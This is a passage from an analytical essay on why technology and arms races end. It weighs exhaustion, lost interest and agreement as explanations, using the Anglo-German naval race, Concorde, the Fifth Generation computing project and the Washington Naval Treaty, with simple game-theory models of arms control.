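Britain had the advantage on most of these counts. It started with a much larger fleet, its yards built faster than anyone else's, and it needed command of the sea to import its food. Admiral Tirpitz nevertheless hoped to exhaust Britain. Naval theorists believed that a fleet two-thirds the size of its attacker's could win a defensive battle, so if Germany had sixty modern battleships by 1918, as it planned, Britain would need ninety. As *Arms Race* explains, German planners judged that Britain could not pay for so many on top of its commitments to the empire.

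Germany's plan depended on battleships staying at roughly the same price. Seligmann (2016), in *The Anglo-German Naval Race, 1898-1914*, describes how Admiral John Fisher, the professional head of the British navy from 1904, set out to make each new class bigger and better armed than the last. Fisher knew this would make existing British ships obsolete too, but he expected Britain to replace them sooner than its rivals could. He told Churchill that for a navy left behind, "a stern chase to pick up is Hell". His first big step was HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906. The new ship offered Germany a fresh start, but to use it Germany had to pay for much larger ships and for dredging its shallow harbours.

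In the table below, the prices and budgets come from Seligmann, the building plans from Maurer, and the final totals from Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). Capital ships are battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battle cruisers.

| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a battleship before the *Dreadnought* | £1.5 million | 24 million marks |
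| Price of the newest type in 1914 | £3.0 million | 50 million marks (projected) |
| Naval budget early in the race | £36.8 million (1904–05) | 233.4 million marks (1905) |
| Naval budget at the end | £48.7 million (1913–14) | 478.9 million marks (1914) |
| Rise in the budget | 32 per cent | 105 per cent |
| New capital ships planned for 1913 | 5 | 3 |
| New capital ships planned for 1914 | 4 | 2 |
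| Modern capital ships built or under construction in August 1914 | 45 | 26 |

The German naval budget in 1914 was still half the British one, at about 20 marks to the pound. So Germany was struggling with a level of naval spending that Britain had passed long before.

Germany's navy law of 1906 provided for three large ships a year, and the law of 1908 raised this to four a year for the next four years. Britain responded with eight ships in 1909. Maurer counts 29 British and 17 German capital ships launched in the busiest years of the race, which began in 1908.

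Britain could raise the money for its ships by changing its taxes, but Germany largely could not. The Liberal government's "People's Budget" of 1909 brought in new revenue, though it caused a constitutional crisis. Britain still felt the strain, and David Lloyd George, the finance minister, called the competition "organised insanity" and pressed Churchill for cuts in the winter of 1913–14. Germany was also a rich country, but powerful political groups resisted the taxes that the navy needed, and its government fell over this in 1909.

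### The army's claim on German money

In the summer of 1911 Germany confronted France over Morocco and came away disappointed. The fleet had given it little leverage, and that winter the government decided to put the army first. It cut the number of new capital ships from four a year to two, with a third in 1913. It also passed army laws in 1912 and 1913, which brought the first large increase in the army's manpower in two decades. The treasury secretary, Adolf Wermuth, resigned in 1912 rather than accept more naval spending, and his successor opposed it just as firmly. Tirpitz hoped to pass another navy law in 1913 to speed up building, but the chancellor and the treasury made him drop it.

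Germany was mostly unwilling, rather than unable, to pay for more battleships. The government paid for the 1913 army law with a one-off tax on wealth, which the Reichstag, the German parliament, passed with Socialist votes. It could presumably have taxed wealth for battleships if enough people had wanted them. But the cost of the two arms races had pushed the national budget into deficit, and a further round would have been very hard to get through parliament, so Germany was close to being unable to pay. German leaders had also lost some interest, because the Moroccan crisis had persuaded them that a fleet would win them less than they had hoped.

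### Haldane's mission and Churchill's holiday

Britain was also trying to negotiate. In February 1912 its war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to seek a slowdown in warship building. The encyclopedia entry *Haldane Mission* attributes the talks' collapse to Germany's insistence that Britain promise to stay neutral in a future war. Meanwhile, Germany was preparing a navy law that added only a few ships but 15,000 officers and men, so that it could keep most of its fleet ready for war all year.

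Churchill replied in Parliament on 18 March 1912 that Britain would start two capital ships for every extra one Germany started, but would also match any German cut. If Germany dropped the three ships it planned for 1913, Britain would drop five. In October 1913 he offered to give up four ships if Germany gave up two, and estimated that this would save Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million over three years. Each saving was less than a tenth of the country's naval spending over that period.

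The Kaiser took Churchill's proposed naval holiday as a personal affront, though even a modest saving should have tempted a government short of money. Tirpitz told the Reichstag's budget committee in February 1914 that Germany would reject the holiday even if Britain proposed it formally. Yet in 1913 he had worried that other members of parliament might accept it. He complained that the demands on taxpayers, together with a general wish for better relations with England, would "pave the way for Churchill's plans". The Kaiser and Tirpitz, who ran naval policy, hardly felt the financial strain that troubled the treasury and much of the Reichstag.

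Historians disagree about what kept shipbuilding down after 1912. *The Anglo-German Naval Rivalry and Informal Arms Control, 1912-1914* (Maurer 1992) argues that both governments had concluded they gained from mutual restraint. In Maurer's view, Churchill's policy worked as tit-for-tat, in which each player copies the other's last move. This would make the slowdown a kind of unwritten agreement. Bönker believes the race was decided almost as soon as it started, that the talks never had a chance, and that the later holiday offers were strictly propaganda.

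Churchill's letters give each view some support. In 1913 he told the foreign secretary that Britain had a profound interest in a halt, and the German ambassador reported that Churchill was serious. But in May 1914 he admitted that he did not expect an agreement. He also needed to defend his naval budget to his own party, and a German refusal would help.

The timing supports exhaustion as the explanation for Germany's cut in shipbuilding. Germany decided to put its army first in the winter of 1911–12, before Churchill made his first offer, and it did not make the cut conditional on anything Britain did. Churchill's policy probably did more to discourage Germany from speeding up again than to cause the cut. By the spring of 1914 Tirpitz himself thought that more ships would only help Churchill keep Britain ahead, much as the follower reasons in the patent races.

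Tirpitz's acceptance of the 16 to 10 ratio in 1913 is weaker evidence for an agreement than it looks. His original aim amounted to 15 to 10, so he conceded very little. The two fleets were also already close to 16 to 10. *Arms Race* gives twenty British dreadnoughts to thirteen German ones at the outbreak of war, or about 15 to 10, and Bönker's larger totals, which include ships under construction, come to about 17 to 10.

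### What the German slowdown left in place

Britain slowed down much less than Germany. It still planned nine new capital ships for 1913 and 1914 together, and its naval budget kept rising. One side's shortage of money can slow both sides. Brazil ordered three modern battleships from British yards from 1906, and Argentina ordered two in reply. Brazil ran into financial trouble and gave up its third ship in 1912, and Argentina slowed down too. The Brazilian foreign minister's death that year may also have helped. Argentina had been building mainly in response to Brazil, whereas Britain also had an empire and other navies to consider.

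The German slowdown was fragile as well. In the spring of 1914 the Kaiser was pressing for more warships, and Tirpitz asked for 150 to 200 million marks above his budget to make the fleet readier for war. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, refused on diplomatic and financial grounds. If Germany had had more money or a more compliant chancellor, the race could easily have picked up again.

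Meanwhile the competition had moved to land. France answered the German army law of 1913 by lengthening military service from two years to three, and Russia adopted a four-year programme to enlarge its army. Military spending by the six European great powers rose by about half between 1908 and 1913, even though the naval race was easing by the end.

Bönker does not think the naval race caused the decision to go to war in August 1914, but he believes that its outcome added to German leaders' panic about losing their place as a world power. Seligmann argues that defeat in the race also made the German navy more warlike. Tirpitz had needed about twenty years of peace to finish his fleet, so from 1898 he had argued against any policy that risked war. Once he could no longer win the race, he lost that reason for caution. In October 1913 he said it would be more honourable for a great nation to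 fight, and perhaps go down, than to give up its future ingloriously.

The race on land gave Germany a stronger reason to hurry. Its army was in a relatively good position in 1914, but its generals expected French reforms to take effect by 1916 and Russia's new railways and larger army to be ready by 1917 or 1918. Germany and Austria-Hungary would find it harder than their opponents to pay for another round of the arms race. A rival that expects to run out of money before its enemies may decide to fight while it still has a chance of winning.

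## The case that races end when the prize loses its value

The lost-interest view holds that most technology races end because the rivals stop believing the technology is worth the price, even when they could easily pay for more. A treasury that refuses to fund another battleship may be short of money, but on this view its officials have more likely decided that battleships are no longer worth buying.

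A prize can lose its value in three ways. One rival may win it, and if the prize was prestige, the loser then gains little by coming second. A substitute may do the same job better, so that nobody needs the original technology, but the rivals usually keep competing, using the substitute instead. Or the technology may fail to deliver what its backers promised, in which case the rivals may come back to it when it improves.

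### Apollo and the treasure fleets

The political scientists Paul Musgrave and Daniel Nexon set out the argument about prestige in 2018 by comparing Apollo with the fleets that Ming China sent across the Indian Ocean in the early fifteenth century. They use the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic capital, which means possessions or feats that people value for the standing they confer. In their account, when others doubt a leading power's right to lead, it spends heavily on whatever symbolic capital its audience currently takes as a sign of leadership, and it stops when the doubt passes.

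The Yongle emperor had good reason to worry that people doubted his right to rule. He took the throne from his nephew in a civil war that ended in 1402, and almost certainly killed him. He then executed hundreds of officials, but the doubts remained. From 1405 he sent out six enormous fleets, the first carrying about 26,000 soldiers. They called at ports that Chinese merchants already knew, and used gifts and sometimes force to get as many as 48 states to acknowledge the emperor as their superior. They brought home ambassadors, foreign rulers and giraffes. The court declared the giraffes to be mythical beasts that appear only under an illustrious ruler.

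Musgrave and Nexon think trade cannot explain the expense of the voyages. Military need doesn't seem to explain it either, since the emperor's military problems were in Mongolia and Vietnam. He died in 1424, and his son cancelled the voyages. The emperor's grandson sent one last fleet, perhaps only to take foreign envoys home. Both successors had inherited the throne legitimately, so they had less need to prove their right to rule.

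Apollo fits the same pattern. In October 1961, six months after Gagarin's flight, an American government survey found that Britons thought the Soviets were ahead in space by 78 per cent to 7, and the French by 80 to 2. Officials found the results so embarrassing that they sent them only to the White House and two agencies. Kennedy looked for the smallest feat that would change people's minds. He asked about a laboratory in space, a flight around the Moon and a robotic landing, but chose a crewed landing because NASA told him nothing less gave a sure chance of winning. By 1969 relations with the Soviet Union had changed, and the victory was worth less than Kennedy had expected. Musgrave and Nexon add that military or economic motives could explain why the race ended only if someone had been disappointed by the returns, and they found no sign of that.

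The argument explains well why both projects started, but less well why they ended. In both cases a new ruler had taken over, and he may have had other tastes. Musgrave and Nexon reject explanations based on military and economic motives, but they never directly test whether cost ended the voyages. The officials who advised the emperor's son to cancel them probably had cost in mind. The Ming court's own records of the voyages are also missing. The treasure fleets had no rival, so they were not part of a technology race. They show that a ruler can lose interest in a display once it has served its purpose, but not how a competitor would have reacted.

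Prestige can also recover its value quickly. The uproar over Sputnik had largely died down by January 1961, but Gagarin's flight revived it that April. A win therefore exhausts the available prestige only until the loser finds another feat that impresses the same audience.

### Costly display

Lilach Gilady's book *The Price of Prestige* explains why governments choose expensive ways to impress each other. Gilady takes the idea of conspicuous consumption from the economist Thorstein Veblen, who used it in 1899 to explain why rich people buy obviously wasteful things. The University of Toronto's summary of the book describes flashy space programmes and unneeded weapons as Veblen goods, for which demand rises with the price. Owning a Moon rocket impresses other governments only if few of them can afford one.

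If rivals want a project because it is expensive, rising costs may keep them in the race until one of them cannot pay, and falling costs may end it, which is nearly the reverse of exhaustion. Gilady's best example of falling costs is United Nations peacekeeping. In a review for the Independent Institute, the political scientist Jessica Trisko Darden notes that Canada, Finland and Austria were the top contributors in 1990. As more countries sent troops, taking part became a weaker sign of a country's rank. By 2018 the top three were Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Rwanda. Gilady concludes that peacekeeping had become "simply too cheap" to keep the middle powers interested.

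Peacekeeping is not a technology, but the same thing could happen to a technology that spreads. Darden's main complaint is that the book does not explain why some states chase prestige and others don't, such as why Brazil bought an aircraft carrier and Argentina did not. Without that explanation, researchers can use the theory to identify a prestige race after it has happened, but not to predict which states will enter one or when they will leave.

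### The nuclear-powered bomber

Weapons give the clearest cases of substitution, because a general wants to destroy the target and has little reason to care how. In 1946 the United States began work on a nuclear-powered bomber, which could stay in the air for days, safe from a surprise attack on its base. Smithsonian magazine's *The World Wasn't Ready for Nuclear-Powered Bombers* (2025) reports that the Air Force flew a B-36 bomber with a working reactor aboard 47 times between 1955 and 1957. The reactor was there to test the shielding, not to power the plane, and the shielded cockpit section alone weighed nearly 12 tons. Nobody found a way to protect the crew while keeping the aircraft light enough to be useful.

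Fear of the Soviet Union helped keep the project going. In 1958 *Aviation Week* reported that the Soviets were already test-flying a nuclear-powered bomber. In fact they had only begun converting an ordinary bomber to carry a reactor, much as the Americans had done. They too eventually decided the idea was impractical.

Kennedy cancelled the American programme on 28 March 1961. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal spending for Congress, put its total cost at $1,040 million. No aircraft had ever flown on nuclear power, and the contractors had not built a prototype.

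According to Smithsonian magazine, progress in long-range missiles meant that further spending was not worth the effort. Kennedy gave Congress a different reason in his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (1961). He wrote that a militarily useful nuclear-powered aircraft was still "very remote" and that reaching a first experimental flight would cost at least another $1 billion. He did cite missiles to justify cutting back the B-70, a conventionally fuelled bomber designed to fly at three times the speed of sound. General Electric, which had developed one of the nuclear engines, later disputed Kennedy's explanation, concluding in its own review of the programme that the government had stopped mainly because it had no military need for a slow bomber with great endurance.

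General Electric had an interest in denying that its engine was the problem, but both explanations can be true. Missiles made a nuclear-powered bomber less valuable, and the need for shielding made it very hard to build. The B-70 is a clearer example of missiles displacing a bomber, because engineers could build it and Kennedy still decided that missiles would do the job for less.

Neither decision slowed the arms race. In the same message, Kennedy asked for ten more submarines armed with Polaris missiles and asked to double the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. The competition had been displaced from bombers to missiles, which shows that a government can lose interest in one weapon while becoming more interested in the race.

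### The supersonic airliner race

Military jets first flew faster than sound in the late 1940s, and engineers assumed that airliners would follow. In 1959 a British government committee estimated that airlines might buy 150 to 500 supersonic aircraft, and warned that Britain could lose the market to other countries if it delayed. The prize was partly revenue and partly prestige, especially for a British aircraft industry that had suffered several expensive failures.

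Britain and France agreed in November 1962 to build Concorde together and split the development cost, which they estimated at £150–170 million. According to an account from San José State University, the agreement set no maximum cost and had no provision for cancelling the project. The Soviet Union had started designing its own supersonic airliner in the late 1950s, which became the Tu-144.

The Americans joined largely because the others were ahead. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the programme records that Najeeb Halaby, the head of the Federal Aviation Agency, warned in 1963 that without a supersonic airliner the country would "lose prestige in the eyes of the world". When the department asked its ambassadors for their views, George Kennan, then in Yugoslavia, replied that flying to Paris in two hours instead of six was of "supreme unimportance", and that the country should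 not treat its competition with the Soviets as a sporting contest. The department advised against rushing to win a race.

On 4 June 1963 Pan American, the leading American international airline, announced options on six Concordes. Kennedy committed the country to a supersonic airliner the next day. According to HistoryNet, he said in private, "We'll beat that bastard de Gaulle," meaning the French president.

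The government wanted an aircraft that was faster than Concorde and carried more. It asked for a range of 4,000 miles and a payload of 30,000 pounds, and none of the manufacturers' first designs met the requirements. The difficulty was partly physical. A thin, swept-back wing works well above the speed of sound but gives poor lift at the lower speeds needed for take-off and landing. The best engines for the two speed ranges also differ. Only about 6 per cent of Concorde's weight could be passengers and cargo, compared with 20 per cent for the Boeing 747, a large subsonic jet that entered service in 1970.

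Noise was another problem. When the military flew supersonic aircraft over St Louis in the early 1960s to test public reaction, 90 per cent of the residents interviewed said the booms interfered with their lives in some way. If governments banned supersonic flight over land, airlines could use supersonic airliners only on ocean routes.

Officials had doubted the economics from the beginning. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought that only profit could justify the project and that it would never be profitable. Eugene Black and Stanley Osborne, two financial advisers appointed by Kennedy, were more hopeful but still advised against racing Concorde, because they expected a better aircraft to win most of the market even if it arrived two or three years later. Being first matters much less in a race for revenue than it did in the race to the Moon.

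Congress stopped the programme in March 1971. The House voted against further funding by 215 to 204, and on 24 March the Senate did so by 51 to 46, although President Nixon personally lobbied undecided senators until the vote, according to *Senate Defeats SST*. In May the administration tried to revive the project, but the Senate refused by 58 to 37, as The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971) reported.

Exhaustion is a poor explanation for these votes. The government had already spent about $1 billion, but the appropriation in dispute in May was only $83.5 million, a tiny sum next to Apollo's budgets. Airlines still had 122 of the aircraft on order. HistoryNet reports that the Senate debate was mostly about whether the airliner made economic sense, though environmental groups got much of the credit for the defeat. Both foreign rivals had flown by then, the Tu-144 in December 1968 and Concorde in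 March 1969, and Congress still declined to compete. But the March votes were close, and a few changed votes would have kept the American program going for at least another year.

Concorde's results supported the sceptics. By 1980 its estimated development cost had reached £1,134 million, according to a parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1980). That was about seven times the original figure, though inflation accounts for part of the rise. The manufacturers built only 16 production aircraft. By the end of 1979 production had cost £366 million in Britain and brought in £146 million, and France had also recovered less than half of its production costs. Pan American had given up its options in January 1973. According to *Concorde History*, five of the aircraft found no buyer, so the two governments sold them to British Airways and Air France for a token franc or pound.

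Fourteen Concordes entered service, and their last commercial flight was in October 2003. The Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months, until June 1978.

Britain lost interest well before Concorde was finished, and its ministers came to regret the project as costs rose. But the agreement with France had the force of a treaty, and Britain stayed in the race because France could have sued for hundreds of millions of pounds if it had withdrawn. France cared less about profit because it wanted a high-technology industry that did not depend on the Americans.

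The race to build supersonic airliners ended mainly because the technology never produced a profitable one. Large subsonic jets also contributed by carrying passengers across the same oceans far more cheaply. Prestige kept a small supersonic fleet flying for 27 years, but no government paid for a successor.

### The Fifth Generation

A rival's plans can start a race before the rival has built anything. In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry invited foreign experts to Tokyo to hear about its Fifth Generation project, which began the next year. A new research institute and the big Japanese electronics firms would spend ten years developing computers that could reason from large stores of knowledge. The machines would use many processors at once, and people would talk to them in ordinary language.

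The plan alarmed Japan's competitors, who had watched Japan overtake them in cars and memory chips. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation* that the United States could lose its lead in computing.

Britain responded in 1983 with the Alvey programme, worth about £350 million over five years, of which the government paid roughly £200 million. It funded joint research by companies and universities on chips, software and expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. That year the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, also began the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which it spent about $1 billion over a decade. DARPA promised the Army a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an electronic co-pilot and the Navy a system to help manage battles. It had wanted a large computing programme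 anyway, and the Japanese threat made Congress easier to persuade, so the United States was only partly racing Japan.

All three programmes produced useful research but missed their largest goals. The Japanese institute built working parallel computers, the largest with 512 processors, and a programming language and operating system for them. The computers could not converse or understand the world as the original plan had suggested. Japanese firms saw little use for them, because ordinary mass-produced processors were improving so quickly that specialised machines struggled to keep an advantage. The ministry had spent more than ¥50 billion, or about $400 million, by the time the main project ended in 1992. It then offered the software free to anyone, which suggests that it did not see the software as a decisive lead.

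By 1987 DARPA's vehicle could follow a road at about 20 kilometres an hour, but it made errors when light and shadow changed, and the agency ended the project soon afterwards. Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office that year, thought AI research was making too little progress and cut its funding sharply. The agency later focused on faster general-purpose computing. In Britain the government declined to fund a successor to Alvey on the same scale, partly because it thought industry should pay for its own research.

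None of these sums was large for a national government, so exhaustion is unlikely to have ended the race. The technology had fallen short, and cheaper conventional computers were a good substitute for much of what it offered. The Americans and the British cut back before the Japanese project finished, so they were probably judging their own results more than Japan's. Still, Japan's slow progress must have made its plan less frightening. The prize loses value when part of it is keeping a rival from getting there first and the rival no longer looks likely to succeed.

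### Lost interest or a loser's excuse

Interest that fades because a technology has failed often returns. Air & Space magazine's *Why We Don't Have an SST* reports that FedEx, Northwest Airlines and McDonnell Douglas talked at a conference in October 1986 as if they were ready to build an airliner that would fly at five times the speed of sound. NASA began a supersonic research programme in 1990 and dropped it in 1999. According to controllabledelay's *Why Concorde Failed*, the American company Boom flew a supersonic demonstrator in 2025, and President Trump ordered regulators that year to set noise limits for such aircraft. These efforts have so far been much smaller than the race of the 1960s.

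Computing recovered more completely. In 2005, less than twenty years after DARPA gave up on its road vehicle, five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course in a contest DARPA organised. Interest in machines that reason also returned, and companies now spend far more on them than the three governments did in the 1980s. Funders may have been right around 1990 about the technology of the time, but their judgement could not determine what the prize would be worth later. A prize of prestige is less likely to return in the same form once someone has won it, because nobody can be first on the Moon again.

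A different objection is that losers have a reason to call the prize worthless. For about twenty years after Apollo 11, Soviet officials denied that they had ever been racing to land a man on the Moon, although their engineers had launched four N1 Moon rockets. If we believed such statements, we would mistake many defeats for lost interest. We would make a similar mistake if we inferred lost interest from falling budgets alone, because the explanation would then fit every race that ended.

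Dated private records are better evidence, because doubts that officials recorded before they fell behind, or while they still had a good chance of winning, are hard to dismiss as excuses. The American doubts about supersonic airliners meet this standard fairly well, because Kennan and McNamara raised them years before Concorde or the Tu-144 flew, although the United States had started late. Keldysh's doubts about the N1 in 1974 are harder to judge, since his government had gone ahead despite his similar doubts in 1963.

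The winner's behaviour is also evidence of whether the prize has lost its value, because a winner has no defeat to explain away. If the prize has lost its value, the winner should cut back too, as the United States did after Apollo and as Britain and France did when they stopped building Concordes once they had the market to themselves. A winner's continued expansion suggests that the prize is still valuable and that the loser was merely beaten.

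How a losing rival responds to a second chance also helps show whether it has lost interest in the prize. If it has, it should stay out even when the price falls or the leader runs into trouble, but if it was only making excuses for losing, it should come back. The United States did not restart its supersonic airliner when Concorde failed to sell, although American firms would have had most of the market open to them. After 1912, by contrast, Tirpitz kept asking for more money, so the German navy at least had not lost interest in battleships.

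## The case that races end by agreement

A navy that still wants battleships and can pay for them may stop building if its rival stops too. On the agreement view, many races continue only because nobody dares to stop alone. Each rival would rather both stopped than both kept racing, so they can stop once each can see what the other is doing and respond to a breach. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, made a similar argument when he opened a naval conference in Washington on 12 November 1921. He offered the other navies a way to stop before they were exhausted, warning that without an agreement the race would "continue so long as ability to continue lasts" (Harding and Hughes, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1921).

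### When restraint pays

In the prisoner's dilemma, two countries build weapons even though they would both be better off if neither did. Each cell of the table gives country A's benefit for the year, then country B's. The numbers are invented, but they reflect that each country does best by building while the other holds back, and worst by holding back while the other builds.

| | B holds back | B builds |
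|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A builds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more by building whether B holds back (5 instead of 3) or builds (1 instead of 0). The same is true of B, so both build and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had held back.

If the countries face the same choice every year, A also has something to lose later. Suppose each country cares about next year's benefit 80 per cent as much as this year's, the following year's 64 per cent as much, and so on. Holding back together for ever is then worth 3 + 2.4 + 1.92 + ..., or 15. If A builds, and B responds by building from the next year onwards, A gets 5 once and then 1 a year, which is worth 9 in total. So A holds back. But if the countries care about next year only 40 per cent as much, holding back is worth 5 and building is worth 5.7. With these payoffs, restraint is stable only if they care at least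 half as much about next year as about this one.

This assumes that B notices at once. If A can build in secret, it collects 5 every year until B finds out. The next table again uses the patient countries, for which holding back is worth 15.

| B's chance of catching A each year | What building in secret is worth to A |
|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 9 |
| 50 per cent | 11.7 |
| 25 per cent | 15 |
| 10 per cent | 19.3 |

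In general, restraint holds if the yearly chance of detection is at least (1 − d)/d, where d is the weight on next year. Here d is 0.8, so a one-in-four chance is just enough, and B doesn't need to trust A or have perfect information.

B does need to respond when it catches A. If it never did, A would get 5 every year, worth 25, and would always build. Sceptics of arms control think this is the usual outcome. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington tends to overlook breaches to protect the negotiating process, and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Similarly, when Germany was openly rearming in breach of the 1919 peace treaty, Britain agreed in 1935 to let the German fleet grow from 14 to 35 per cent of the size of the British fleet (Lippert, 2025, *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*).

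### Why states refuse inspectors

If a modest chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, rivals should be able to achieve it by letting each other's inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, therefore doubt that fear of cheating alone can explain the shortage of agreements. They argue that inspectors may also see things that would help their own side win a war or an arms race, so states refuse the inspections that would make a deal work.

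In their model, one state might build new arms and the other watches it. Without inspectors, a deal is possible only if

d[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ dλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. Building costs k and has a probability λ of producing finished weapons in the current period. G is how much better off the builder would be with those weapons than if it were caught and punished. On the left, S is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance, which is what the two states save by not racing or fighting. The builder loses that reward if it finishes the weapons, because finished weapons are obvious, or if the other state detects the work first, which happens with probability τ. As before, d is the weight on the next period.

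A deal without inspectors is therefore harder for weapons that states can build quickly, that would greatly shift the balance of power, or that look like civilian goods. If spying alone does not make τ high enough, inspectors can raise it, but only up to the point where the watching state would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal. Suppose, in the earlier example, that spies have a 10 per cent chance of catching A each year and the deal requires 25 per cent. If A can safely admit enough inspectors to raise the chance to 40 per cent, any level from 25 to 40 will do. If A can safely raise it only to 20 per cent, there is no deal, although both countries would be better off with one.

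Iraq in the 1990s is the clearest example. It had suspended its programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the programmes without learning about his security. American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof that he had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

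Coe and Vaynman find the same problem between the world wars. France would not accept limits on armies and air forces without inspectors. Britain refused inspectors because they would have revealed how little war material it had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". The governments never agreed on such limits. Hughes did not propose a limit on naval aircraft, because navies could easily adapt commercial ones. Battleships were easier to monitor because they took years to build, usually in the open, and looked unlike any other ship. The British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one from some source before long.

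The model goes too far in predicting that rivals will always reach a deal if inspection reveals no other secrets. *To Arms Control or Not* (2010) compares the Soviet-American nuclear competition with the naval race between Britain and France in the nineteenth century. Warships were presumably no easier to hide then, yet Britain and France never negotiated over them. The superpowers tied their arms competition to the rest of their relationship, whereas Britain and France mostly kept the two apart. Differences in intelligence did not explain why only the superpowers negotiated. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, similarly thinks we need to know why adversaries negotiate at all before asking how they could enforce a deal.

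### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington conference linked naval arms to disputes in the Pacific and East Asia. Its agenda covered both, and it produced a naval treaty as well as one that replaced Britain's alliance with Japan.

Hughes began with a specific offer. The United States had started sixteen capital ships under its 1916 programme and finished one. It would scrap the other fifteen, which The Spectator (1921) listed as nine battleships and six battle cruisers with a planned total of 618,000 tons. It had already spent more than $330 million on them, and some were over 80 per cent complete. In return, he asked Britain to give up four new battle cruisers totalling 172,000 tons, and Japan to give up seven new ships totalling 288,100 tons and eight more that it had planned but not begun. All three would also scrap many older ships. In *Hughes Thrills Arms Delegates* (1921), the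 Associated Press put the total at 66 ships and 1,878,043 tons.

The five powers signed a treaty on 6 February 1922 that kept most of this plan. Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a new battleship on Hughes's list. To balance it, the United States finished two more of its ships and Britain built two new ones. The full terms are in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924).

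| Limit in tons | United States | Britain | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

The first three columns show the 5:5:3 ratio. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. No country could start building one for ten years, until 12 November 1931, except for the two British ships and a small allowance for France and Italy. The United States, Britain and Japan also promised not to strengthen their bases on most of their Pacific islands, which made Japan safer near home. Each country had to tell the others when it replaced a ship and how large the new one was, but the treaty did not provide for inspectors.

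Japan's naval planners had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage, not 60. Herbert Yardley's Cipher Bureau, a secret office in New York, was reading Tokyo's telegrams, so the Americans knew that Japan would settle for less. According to the U.S. Army, Yardley's staff deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages from the delegations over a few months. Some translations arrived after the newspapers had printed the news, according to NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021), but others helped the American negotiators press Japan to accept its minimum.

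Code-breaking probably affected the terms of the agreement more than its existence. The difference between 60 and 70 per cent was 52,500 tons, or one and a half of the largest battleships allowed. Japan had good reason to sign at either figure. Its chief delegate, the navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, saw that a treaty would shrink the American fleet as well as his own, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains.

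The Americans also wanted several things at once. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as aims of negotiation, and argues that governments usually pursue more than one. At Washington the United States saved money, eased its rivalry with Japan and gained equality with the British fleet.

### The move to cruisers

Hughes had wanted to limit smaller warships too. He proposed limiting the United States and Britain to 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers each, and Japan to 270,000, with separate limits on submarines. The treaty limited each smaller warship to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but set no limit on how many a navy could build. When France ratified the treaty in 1923, it declared that the ratios could not apply to other kinds of ship.

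The competition soon moved to cruisers, and designers treated the 10,000-ton maximum as a target. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to settle the matter, and the encyclopedia entry *Washington Naval Conference* dates the cruiser race from that year to 1930. The main weakness of an agreement that covers only what the rivals can easily count is that competition can shift to whatever it leaves out.

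The same three powers closed most of the gap in London in April 1930 by setting tonnage totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan's total was about 60 per cent of the American one for heavy cruisers and 70 per cent for destroyers, and the two were equal for submarines. In the treaty's first article, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the powers also agreed not to start any replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936, which extended the battleship holiday to fifteen years.

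In theory, a fixed end date undermines an agreement. Nobody can punish a breach in the final year, so both sides will build beyond the limits then. That leaves no reward for restraint in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. The Washington treaty had no fixed end date, since it would continue after 31 December 1936 unless a member gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, after nationalists who opposed the limits had gained influence in its navy and government.

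Britain, the United States and France signed a weaker treaty in 1936, which kept the 35,000-ton limit and reduced battleship guns to 14 inches. The new gun limit depended on Japan's consent, which Japan refused. Britain started two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the old limits lapsed, and Japan began the *Yamato*, far above 35,000 tons, that November. The system collapsed because Japan openly left it, not because any country had secretly built a fleet.

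### Whether the money had run out anyway

All three navies were short of money in 1921, so perhaps exhaustion ended the battleship race and the treaty only made the end official. Harding described a world "staggering with debt", and Hughes said economic demands had made limits necessary. *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, in The National Interest, quotes Japanese delegates as saying they wanted to escape "the burden of defense that stifles our industry". Japan had 55 per cent as many capital ships as the United States but only 18 per cent of its economic output, according to the encyclopedia entry *Washington Naval Treaty*. The 5:5:3 ratio also roughly matched the existing fleets, according to EBSCO.

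But the ratio did not match the fleets under construction. The next table adds the new ships that the three countries gave up, or that were on Hughes's list, to those they kept when the treaty began. It leaves out the eight Japanese ships not yet started and the old ships close to retirement.

| Capital ships in tons | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept when the treaty began | 500,650 | 580,450 | 301,320 |
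| Other new ships on Hughes's list | 618,000 | 172,000 | 254,300 |
| Total if each had finished them | 1,118,650 | 752,450 | 555,620 |

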